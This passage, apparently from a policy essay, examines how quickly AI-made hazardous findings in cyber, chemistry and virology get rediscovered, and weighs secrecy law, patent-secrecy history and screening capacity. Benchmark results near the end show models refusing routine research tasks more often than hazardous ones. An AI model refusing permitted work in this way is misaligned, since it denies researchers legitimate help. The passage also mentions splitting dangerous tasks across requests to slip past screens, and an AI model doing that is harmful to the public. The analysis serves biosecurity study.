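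The general idea had therefore stayed secret for about six years and the practical method for less than four. These times are similar to the half-lives for software flaws, even though only a few dozen academics worked on cryptography at the time. Two related secrets can't establish a rate, but they show that rediscovery can be quick in a small field. It can be even quicker when people know there is something to find, as happened when outsiders worked out the hydrogen-bomb secret during the *Progressive* lawsuit.

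### Running the model again

Cocks's secret lasted until other people with similar training had a similar idea. When a model makes the finding, another user of the same model may only need to ask a similar question, because withholding the result doesn't remove the model's ability to produce it. A rerun will not always succeed, since the answer can depend on the exact question, private data or how much computing the user can afford. But rediscovery depends much less on luck than it did when another person had to come up with the idea.

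Open-source maintainers were already arguing about this in spring 2026, in a mailing-list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Maintainers normally embargo a newly reported flaw, which means everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix is ready. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to drop embargoes for flaws found with AI, assuming others could find them just as easily. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed and argued that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public.

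Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, said that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw before its embargo had ended. Douglas Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. A pseudonymous contributor disagreed, having reported a dozen or so flaws to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate.

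These are impressions from a few projects. Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% from 2017, but it is a rough figure for one program. Even so, the reports suggest that the software half-lives are out of date for flaws that AI can find. The doubter's experience is compatible with Lang's, because a model may find some flaws on almost every attempt and others hardly ever.

Ten thousand copies of one AI model amount to fewer than ten thousand independent searchers, because they share the same training and tend to look in the same places. They greatly increase the chance of rediscovery for a finding that the model reaches easily, but hardly change it for one that took an unusual question or rare data. A developer could estimate which kind of finding it had by giving the model the original research goal many times, without hints, and counting how often it reached the finding again.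 Repeating this with the best open-weight models would be more informative, since anyone can run those. The test would create more copies of the finding, so the developer would need to run it in a secure system.

Better searchers may also find different things. Ablon and Bogart note that a low rate of rediscovery could mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that they are so plentiful that two groups seldom find the same one. The second possibility fits the toxic compounds in Case A. Two companies' software may each list 40,000 candidates with little overlap. Any particular compound could then stay secret for decades, but it matters more how soon an attacker could find another that is just as bad.

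The university's prediction in Case B may be closer to the opposite extreme. If only a few changes would help the virus evade immunity, good models will tend to predict the same ones.

### The open-weight lag

The user in Case C has to wait until an open-weight model is good enough to make the finding. The wait is now a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model had a benchmark score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

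Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the lag at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

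These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers could not have seen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. AISI adds that open models may take longer to match the jump two closed models made in April 2026 than they took to match earlier progress.

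The evidence for biology is weaker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological as well as cyber tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. A model that is a few months behind on test tasks would not necessarily make a particular discovery a few months later, but no better measure is public.

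Rediscovery is unlikely while only a few companies can run a capable enough system, then quickly becomes much more likely. Suppose the hazard rate starts at the level implied by 12.7% a year and rises tenfold after six months, when an open-weight model catches up. The half-life would be just under a year, compared with about five years without the rise and six months if the higher rate applied from the start.

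All these lags run from the day a closed model became public, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A finding from an unreleased model could therefore stay secret for several months longer. The university in Case B doesn't get this extra time, because it uses a model that anyone can buy. A journal can easily take three months to review a paper, and by then an open-weight model may have roughly the same general ability as the model that made the prediction.

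AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Once that time ends, it is hard to restore, because developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year.

### Theft and the least cautious holder

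Theft can expose a finding without anyone rediscovering it, and the model adds this risk to the hazard rate. If the chance of rediscovery is 12.7% a year, a further 5% yearly chance of theft cuts the half-life from about five years to under four. If AI has already raised the rediscovery hazard tenfold, the same risk of theft shortens a six-month half-life by about a week. Guarding a finding is therefore most valuable when it is hard to rediscover, for example because it depends on private data or an unreleased model.

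Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb design, so it did not have to rediscover everything itself. A more recent theft hints that secrecy can protect some findings until they are stolen. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been seen in attacks and fixed. They warn against calculating a rate from this, because outsiders don't know how large or typical the sample was. Still, the leak gave criminals flaws that outsiders had apparently not found.

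When an AI makes a dangerous finding, a thief can steal the finding or the model that produced it. Stealing the model can expose more, because it may also produce findings that its developer has never seen. A thief could also steal the developer's logs, which may contain dangerous results that nobody has read yet.

A secret can also come out because an honest person thinks it should. Suppose N people or organisations hold a finding and each decides independently, with probability p, that releasing it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, that chance is about 40% with ten holders and just over 50% with 14.

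When any member of a group can publish alone, the person who most underestimates the danger, or most overestimates the benefit, decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when everyone is careful and means well. Joliot-Curie had respectable reasons for publishing in 1939, but his decision made the restraint of the physicists in New York pointless. The American board that considered the H5N1 papers avoided the problem by voting. If any of its 18 members could have published the papers alone, one member could have released them against the wishes of the other 17.

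The formula assumes that holders decide independently, so it overstates the risk if they talk to one another or share the same views. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each holder should give weight to what the others think and hesitate to act alone. This is good advice for holders who know about each other, but it is harder to follow after independent rediscovery, when two laboratories may each believe that they alone have the finding. A trusted office that received findings from both could tell each that another laboratory had the same finding, without naming it. That would help with both decisions, since a finding that three laboratories have made in a month will probably not stay secret for long.

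Automated research adds to N in ways that are easy to overlook. The holders include every employee who can open the shared folder, every contractor with access to the logs and perhaps an AI agent that can post online. Deleting a list that nobody needs, as the company in Case A could, takes almost no effort and reduces N.

### Whether attackers would look

The strongest objection to this pessimistic calculation is that a rediscovered finding is dangerous only if the person who rediscovers it wants to cause harm and knows how to use it. Most of those searching are students, companies and security researchers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently hurt nobody.

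The best data are again on software. CyberScoop reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that an Anthropic project produced more than 23,000 findings, which led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

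This is reassuring about software, but less so about weapons. Hackers have thousands of flaws to choose from, so they may ignore most of them in favor of easier ones. A share of 1.3% would be alarming if each finding could kill thousands of people. Attacks on software are also coming sooner. Joos reports that the median time from disclosure to first confirmed attack has fallen from 120 days to 80, and that in about 23% of cases the attack came on or before the day of disclosure. AI also weakens the objection's point about skill, since a model that can make a finding may be able to explain how to use it.

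### What defenders can do with the delay

Another reply is that a short delay can be enough. In the middle row of the earlier table, with the hazard at ten times its old level, a secret has a half-life of six months. It would still have an 89% chance of lasting one month, which is long enough to repair many software flaws. It would have a 29% chance of lasting eleven months, roughly the time from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first approvals of well-tested vaccines, and about a 7% chance of lasting the two years that Wittmann's team took.

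The value of secrecy therefore depends on how quickly defenders can prepare. Work that speeds up the defence, such as preparing vaccine factories in advance, can help as much as work that keeps the finding secret for longer. Officials could also base the length of a secrecy order on how much time defenders need, instead of renewing it every year by default.

Delaying disclosure is useful only if someone makes use of the time. GCHQ gained little from discovering public-key cryptography first because it did not put the idea to wide use before others published. In Case B, withholding the university's prediction for six months would protect people only if vaccine designers worked on it during those months.

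A defence can also reveal the threat it protects against. Bagnall observes that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a published fix, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could do this before users had received the fix. A vaccine that targets one unusual change in a virus might similarly reveal the threat to a skilled reader. Defenders may therefore have to keep quiet until their protection has reached people, which takes longer than making it.

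### Controls on materials

Someone who has a dangerous finding still needs materials to turn it into a weapon, and controls on those materials keep working after the finding becomes public. For example, much of the basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but only nine countries have them, in large part because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make or buy.

The declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also cover some precursors, the ingredients for chemical weapons. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates export licences for precursors, pathogens and related equipment. For viruses, the main checkpoint is the DNA screening that the user in Case C might face.

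Controls on precursors and DNA are weaker than nuclear controls, because industry needs many precursors in large quantities and DNA is cheap and easy to post. American guidance from 2010 asked DNA suppliers to screen their orders but did not require it. Some laboratories can now make DNA on their own machines without ordering from a supplier, so screening happens only if the manufacturer has built it into the machine.

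Controls that depend on lists work poorly for new inventions. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists only in 2019, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but suppliers and customs officers have to know what to look for. A new compound from Case A would not be on any list, and its precursors might not be either.

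Officials could add the compound publicly, but that would reveal that it works. They could tell suppliers in confidence, but then the unilateralist's formula applies again. If 50 suppliers each had a 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of a leak would be 39%, almost as high as for ten holders with a 5% chance each. SecureDNA, a free DNA screening system, partly solves this problem for DNA orders by using encryption to let suppliers check an order against a database of hazards without being able to read the database.

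## What secrecy rules suppress besides the danger

An encrypted screening database can stop a dangerous DNA order without hiding any science from the public. Most secrecy rules are less precise. A rule overreaches when it suppresses more than the danger justifies. It may unlawfully restrict speech, deprive people of useful or protective knowledge, or give officials power that no outsider can check. A rule can do one of these without the others. The patent secrecy orders of the Second World War, for example, were probably lawful but slowed later invention.

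### Bans on publication

American courts have been hostile to prior restraint, the blocking of speech before publication, since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close newspapers they found "malicious, scandalous and defamatory", and one judge had closed a weekly that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four, though officials could still sue for libel after publication. The court allowed exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

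In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court started from a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and held that the government had not justified this one. It did not specify what would have been enough in its unsigned opinion, which is only a few paragraphs long.

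Lawyers often take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

Hazardous findings fit this test badly. In Case B, the damage is not certain, because nobody knows whether the university's prediction about the virus is true. Nor is it direct or immediate, because someone would have to make the virus and release it. Much the same is true of the company's list of poisons in Case A. The damage could well be irreparable, and Judge Warren gave that great weight in the *Progressive* case, but no higher court has endorsed his approach. A specific statute would help the government, since several justices in 1971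 stressed that Congress had not authorised the ban, but the constitutional test would still apply.

The government can more easily justify punishing people after they publish, especially if they meant harm. Federal law already makes it a crime to spread information on making weapons of mass destruction, intending that someone use it for a violent federal crime. This law could cover a company that sold its list to terrorists, but not scientists who publish in a journal for good reasons. Prosecution also comes too late to contain the finding.

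A system that requires permission to publish must also meet procedural requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court allowed such review only if the censor decides quickly, goes to court to justify any ban, and bears the burden of proof there. The court must also rule promptly. A statutory board for biology papers would probably need the same safeguards.

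### Whether AI output is speech

These cases all involved human speakers. If a court decided that a model's output is not protected speech, officials might be able to restrict it without meeting such a demanding test.

The case for First Amendment protection of AI output rests on the rights of the people who make and use the model. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that a company can use a model to express its own views, much as it uses employees. They concede that the company's claim is harder to assess when nobody at the company could have predicted the output. But they think courts may not need to settle this, because users have their own rights to receive information and to create speech with the model's help. Volokh (2024) adds in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that existing exceptions to First Amendment protection, such as the one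 for defamation, would still apply.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model answers a question. The model has no such rights. Its developers did not write the answer and may know nothing about the subject. The user wanted something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than another person's reply would be. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants to leave room for safety laws, but he thinks the government would still have to respect people's interest in hearing output and in using models as tools for their own speech. He thinks those interests call for less demanding legal tests, which most well-drafted safety laws would pass.

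A court's choice of precedent would determine how weak the tests are. Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that officials needed only a legitimate and genuine reason to keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The opposing precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a law requiring Americans to request "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener’s First Amendment*, concludes from *Lamont* that listeners have rights even when the speaker has none. Salib thinks the case was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves.

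*Lamont* seems the closer match for a secrecy rule. Mandel's American audience could still read his books, but people denied a hazardous finding may have no other way to learn it. Salib's own test for tools of speech requires the government to leave other channels open. Still, a judge faced with credible instructions for causing mass death would probably look for a way to uphold the ban under either approach.

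The main ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking with a chatbot for months. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. But according to Courthouse News, she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that speech means stringing words together, and that the real question is who is speaking.

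The case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found in July that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The next answer may come from a Florida suit over a shooting that a widow says ChatGPT helped plan. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence.

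### When a person wants to publish

The dispute over AI output matters less for rules about publication. The scientists in Case B have read the model's prediction, judged it worth reporting and put their names on a paper, so the paper is their speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) doubts that having a listener is enough to turn output into speech, but it accepts that people keep their rights when they speak through a model. Salib agrees that users can adopt a model's words as their own. The government would therefore face the full test for prior restraint even if courts accepted his theory.

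The company in Case A would also be speaking if it published its list, although a list of molecules expresses no opinion. Dobson Santiago points out that in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated even the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. In Case C, the foreign user has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to read the user's post may have some.

The status of AI output matters more for rules that apply before anyone decides to publish. Congress might require developers to block certain answers, or penalise dangerous outputs found in testing. If courts accepted Salib's view, these rules would be much easier to defend than a ban on a scientist's paper. They would also apply early enough to cover results that nobody has read.

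### What defenders and other researchers lose

A lawful rule can still do harm by keeping a finding from people who need it. Vaccine designers need to know which part of a virus might change. Laboratories need the same detail to check that their diagnostic tests, which look for particular sequences, would still work. Doctors need to know how a poison acts on the body to choose a treatment, and AI developers need examples of dangerous output to test whether their filters catch it. The botulinum case shows that such losses happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

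The best measurements come from patents. During the Second World War, the patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, about one in every 25 filed. In the broad category that included radar, it kept a quarter to a third of applications secret at the height of the programme. It lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used this abrupt end to study the orders' effects.

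Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies that had a larger share of their wartime applications placed under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks many did less research, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large companies.

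The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company, for terms that were new in wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

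The effect on later inventors was harder to measure, because officials had chosen the more important inventions, which tend to be cited more anyway. Gross therefore compared secret patents filed in different years. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was released within months. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after he allowed for differences between fields and years. The gap was concentrated in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed later work more than it prevented it.

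Gross found no such effect for government research contractors. This may be because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other trusted people. If so, vetted access can prevent some of the loss. But contractors also had a government customer and other advantages, so this is weak evidence.

The orders appear to have kept secrets, too. Gross tracked how often words that first entered the patent record during the war appeared in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than others until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it can't show whether spies copied the patent applications, since those copies wouldn't appear in published text.

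Wartime results apply only partly to biology, but the programme's scale is a useful comparison. Secrecy orders are now so rare that they probably do little damage to research as a whole. A rule covering most work on dangerous viruses would be much closer in scale to the wartime programme, and many of the people it restricted would be working on defences against those viruses.

### Decisions nobody can correct

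The wartime programme also shows why officials keep secrets for too long. Any one of four reviewing agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted the order. Lifting an order took two to six months, and an official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave the order in place. Gross found 4,837 orders in one agency's records, of which only 311 were marked as lifted.

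Each official had reason for this caution. An official who released a dangerous invention might take the blame for a disaster, but nobody would blame one who kept a harmless invention secret, because the public would not know what it had lost. The inventors knew, but the letter announcing the order offered them no appeal.

Justice William Douglas made a similar point in 1971, writing in a U.S. Supreme Court opinion that government secrecy is "fundamentally anti-democratic, perpetuating bureaucratic errors". Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had argued the government's case against publishing the Vietnam history, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that its publication threatened national security. If the newspapers had lost, the government could have gone on citing a danger that nobody outside it could assess.

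Secrecy powers can also come to serve commercial ends. In 2012, prompted by the House of Representatives, the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect "economic security", meaning American companies' full return on their research. Companies and legal associations objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and discourage research, and the Invention Secrecy Act still doesn't allow secrecy orders on this ground. But Gross notes that established firms may benefit when rivals cannot sell or build on new inventions, and large firms suffered less from the wartime orders.

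Officials could use a safety rule to suppress speech they dislike. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in *Garcia*, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. A rule limited to weapons would be harder to abuse so openly, but it could still be misused. For example, an AI system might find that a common industrial chemical is far more toxic than its maker has admitted. That finding could help a poisoner, but it would also embarrass the maker and the regulator that approved the chemical. If the regulator had a say in keeping the finding secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was suppressed to prevent poisonings or to avoid embarrassment.

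### Narrow rules and broad rules

Legislators could try to prevent overreach by drafting narrowly. Salib advises them to target material help with synthesising especially dangerous compounds, rather than all outputs about chemistry. This is sensible advice for a law that has to survive in court, but such a law would probably miss the company's list in Case A, which contains no instructions for making anything and whose most dangerous compounds nobody has identified. It would also miss the university's prediction in Case B, which is not about a compound.

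A broader rule might cover any output that could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. That would include both findings, but also the toxicity predictions that drug companies use to discard unsafe candidates and the forecasts of viral change that vaccine designers rely on. Officials have seen rules prove too narrow before, when the chemical weapons lists omitted the Novichok agents, and too broad, when NIH suspended tuberculosis projects in 2025.

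Any secrecy rule broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers will also cover much harmless research. Legislators could limit the damage by separating the power to review findings from the power to suppress them. Researchers would notify an office about findings in a broad category and hold them back for perhaps 30 days. The office would then have to release each finding unless it could prove to a judge that the finding poses a specific danger.

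The wartime evidence offers some support for this, since short periods of secrecy appear to have hindered later inventors less than long ones did. But even a 30-day hold on a paper is a prior restraint, and it would affect many authors whose work is harmless. A voluntary hold, or one limited to results from commercial AI systems before anyone has decided to publish them, would be easier to defend but would miss more findings.

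### Safeguards

An expiry date is probably the most useful safeguard, provided that secrecy ends if officials do nothing. The one-year limit on today's secrecy orders is weak because officials can keep renewing them. The wartime programme ended more firmly. In August 1945, agencies got 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and all other orders lapsed. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. This worked because officials had already read the applications. The same rule could release something dangerous if it were applied to a store of AI results that nobody had examined.

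An independent appeal matters most to authors who think a secrecy order is mistaken. The Secretary of Commerce hears these appeals now, and a judge would be more independent. The short deadlines and burden of proof that *Freedman* requires would also help, and the author would need a lawyer cleared to see the evidence. An appeal is likely to correct plain errors, such as an order on something already in print. It would help less in close cases, because few judges will overrule an expert who predicts thousands of deaths.

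Agencies could become more selective about what they keep secret if they had to compensate inventors from their own budgets. But few inventors have received much under the current law, and payment would address only part of the loss. The scientists in Case B would lose credit for a discovery, which is hard to value in money, and vaccine designers who never heard of the prediction could not claim anything.

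Outside experts with security clearances could do more for defenders, because they could use a finding as well as judge it. A panel of only weapons specialists would tend to share the agency's fears, so the panel should also include vaccine designers, toxicologists and others with a professional reason to want openness. But an expert who has seen the secret may no longer be free to criticise the decision in public. Soghoian fears this has happened with the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026.

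Published statistics let people without clearance follow how officials use their secrecy powers. Useful figures would include the number of orders, the agencies that requested them, how long they last and how many appeals succeed. Such figures showed that the 2024 surge in patent secrecy did not come from private inventors. They can't show whether a particular order was justified, and small numbers can give away sensitive information. If a health agency that had never requested an order reported one, readers would know that someone had found something dangerous. An annual total for biology and chemistry together would reveal less.

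## Whether review can keep up with AI output

A 30-day hold on risky findings is useful only if somebody can review them within 30 days. Existing review systems were built on the assumption that reviewers can keep up, because people have made few such findings, and slowly. The patent office issues about one new secrecy order for every 4,700 applications, and an expert board spent months on two H5N1 papers. Reviewers have also been able to question human authors, as when Fouchier clarified his results for the H5N1 board.

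### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. Jacobs (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. In August, OpenAI had published only ten results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The average October result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000.

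Human readers can't work at that speed. One of the papers is 199 pages long. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin".

Readers also have no author to ask. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A reviewer inside the company could question the model, perhaps more easily than they could question a busy professor. But outsiders had no access to it, and a model's account of how it reached a result may be wrong.

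Mathematics is probably the easiest field to review, because computers can check proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof. No equivalent check exists for a predicted poison or change to a virus. Even in mathematics, a proof checker tests only whether a result is true. A correct proof could describe an attack on a cipher, and somebody would have to understand what the result is good for to notice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find some.

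AI output is harder to measure in other sciences. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Newer figures are difficult to produce because detectors have to keep up with new models, a problem that *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines. Such estimates are also a poor measure of discovery by AI, since most of these scientists probably used it to polish papers about their own findings.

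The number of candidate molecules is more relevant. At the speed of the toxicity search by Urbina and colleagues, a single 2015 Mac would list a million compounds in less than a week.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose AI systems produce a million outputs, 100 of them hazardous, and a filter catches 99% of the hazardous outputs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 hazardous outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are hazardous. If a specialist needs two hours to judge each one, the review takes about 20,200 hours, or ten person-years.

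Suppose a filter screens N outputs, of which a share p are hazardous. It catches a share s of the hazardous outputs and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, and each flag takes h hours to review. Review then takes hN[ps + (1 − p)f] hours, and the share of flags that are correct is ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]. When hazards are rare, the review time is close to hNf, so it depends very little on how many hazards there are or how many the filter catches.

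| Change to the example | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Person-years of review | Hazards the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,098 | 1.0% | 10 | 1 |
| Filter catches 90% of hazards | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 hazards instead of 100 | 10,980 | 9.0% | 11 | 10 |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,099 | 9.0% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Filter wrongly flags 6.8% | 68,092 | 0.1% | 68 | 1 |
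| Each flag takes 30 minutes | 10,098 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ten times as many outputs and hazards | 100,980 | 1.0% | 101 | 10 |

The false-flag rate affects the review workload more than any other number, and it can vary widely with the breadth of the filter. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, applied three filters of increasing breadth to a large collection of coronavirus papers. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest 70.40%. At those rates, if each flagged document took two hours to review, screening a million documents would require about five person-years of review with the narrowest filter and about 700 with the broadest.

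A large AI company could afford ten person-years of review. But if its systems produced a million outputs every week, it would need more than 500 full-time reviewers, and suitable people are scarce. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

Reviewers will also make mistakes. In the original example, they see about 100 harmless items for every hazardous one, and after a few weeks they may start clearing flags by habit. If they wrongly cleared a tenth of the real hazards, they would let through ten, while the filter missed one.

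### Harmless results that are dangerous together

This calculation treats each output separately, but results that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. One project might report that a compound is toxic, another that it is stable in air, and a third that it is easy to make. Chemists publish all three kinds of result, and a reviewer who saw only one would probably be right to clear it, but someone who read all three would have a candidate weapon. The government argued similarly in the *Progressive* case that public facts could be dangerous when combined.

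Nobody can check every combination of outputs. A million outputs form about 500 billion pairs, so a filter that wrongly flagged only one pair in a billion would still raise 500 false alarms. It would also miss the example above, which requires combining three results.

A more practical approach is to judge each new result in light of what the same project or customer already has. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for AI agents that design genomes, and its tests include attempts to split a dangerous task across several requests. The screen raised no false alarms in 180 harmless sessions that also spanned several requests. This is encouraging, but with a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.7%.

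Even a reviewer with a good memory sees only some of the relevant results. The three results on the compound might come from three companies, or two of them might already be in the literature. The last one might appear next year, so a result that was safe to clear today could become dangerous later. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, makes the related point that AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing are each useful alone, but together they can turn a digital design into a physical product.

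### AI systems as first reviewers

Having AI do most of the reading could make review manageable. If a second filter, as accurate as the first, checked the 10,098 flags and made its mistakes independently, it would send specialists 98 hazards and 100 false alarms, which they could review in about 400 hours. This assumes that the filters are this accurate and don't tend to make the same mistakes.

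Screening of DNA orders comes close to the required accuracy. Since August 2025, NIST has run a monthly test with 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known harmless ones. In July 2026, the median DNA supplier caught 96.75% of the hazards, and median accuracy was 97.88%. A supplier with both scores would wrongly flag about 1% of the harmless sequences, as in the example. To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the hazards but needs only 75% overall accuracy, so it could pass while wrongly flagging nearly half the harmless sequences.

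These results are less reassuring for new findings, because this kind of screening mainly compares orders with known hazards. The Wittmann disclosure showed that AI tools can redesign a protein so that it no longer looks like the original. Able, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, therefore argue for screening sequences by what they do. That requires more judgment and may raise error rates. The screen in *BioFirewall* wrongly flagged 6.8% of about 605 genes that no source linked to any hazard.

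AI systems have done much worse at judging research tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on tasks written by 14 experts. Each combination attempted 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and most refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

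The combinations that refused hazardous tasks more often also refused routine ones more often (correlation 0.91). This suggests they differed mainly in how cautious they were, and much less in how well they could tell the two apart. Most refusals came from developers' filters, which seem to have reacted to alarming words before the model could examine the data.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to review each task and judge whether someone should carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when models were simply asked to do the work. The improvement is small, and it is uncertain because the filters blocked many tasks before the models could judge them. The tasks were also difficult by design, so these rates would not apply to a million ordinary outputs, and more capable models have appeared since.

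Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried something closer to routine review. Their keyword filter on titles and abstracts kept 4.5% of 52,713 preprints from bioRxiv, the main biology preprint server. GPT-4.1 then scored 1,000 of these on 17 signs of dual-use risk and flagged 232. If those 1,000 were typical of the filtered preprints, the whole process would flag about 550 preprints over two years, or about 1% of the total. Specialists could read those in about half a person-year, so reviewing preprints at their current volume looks manageable.

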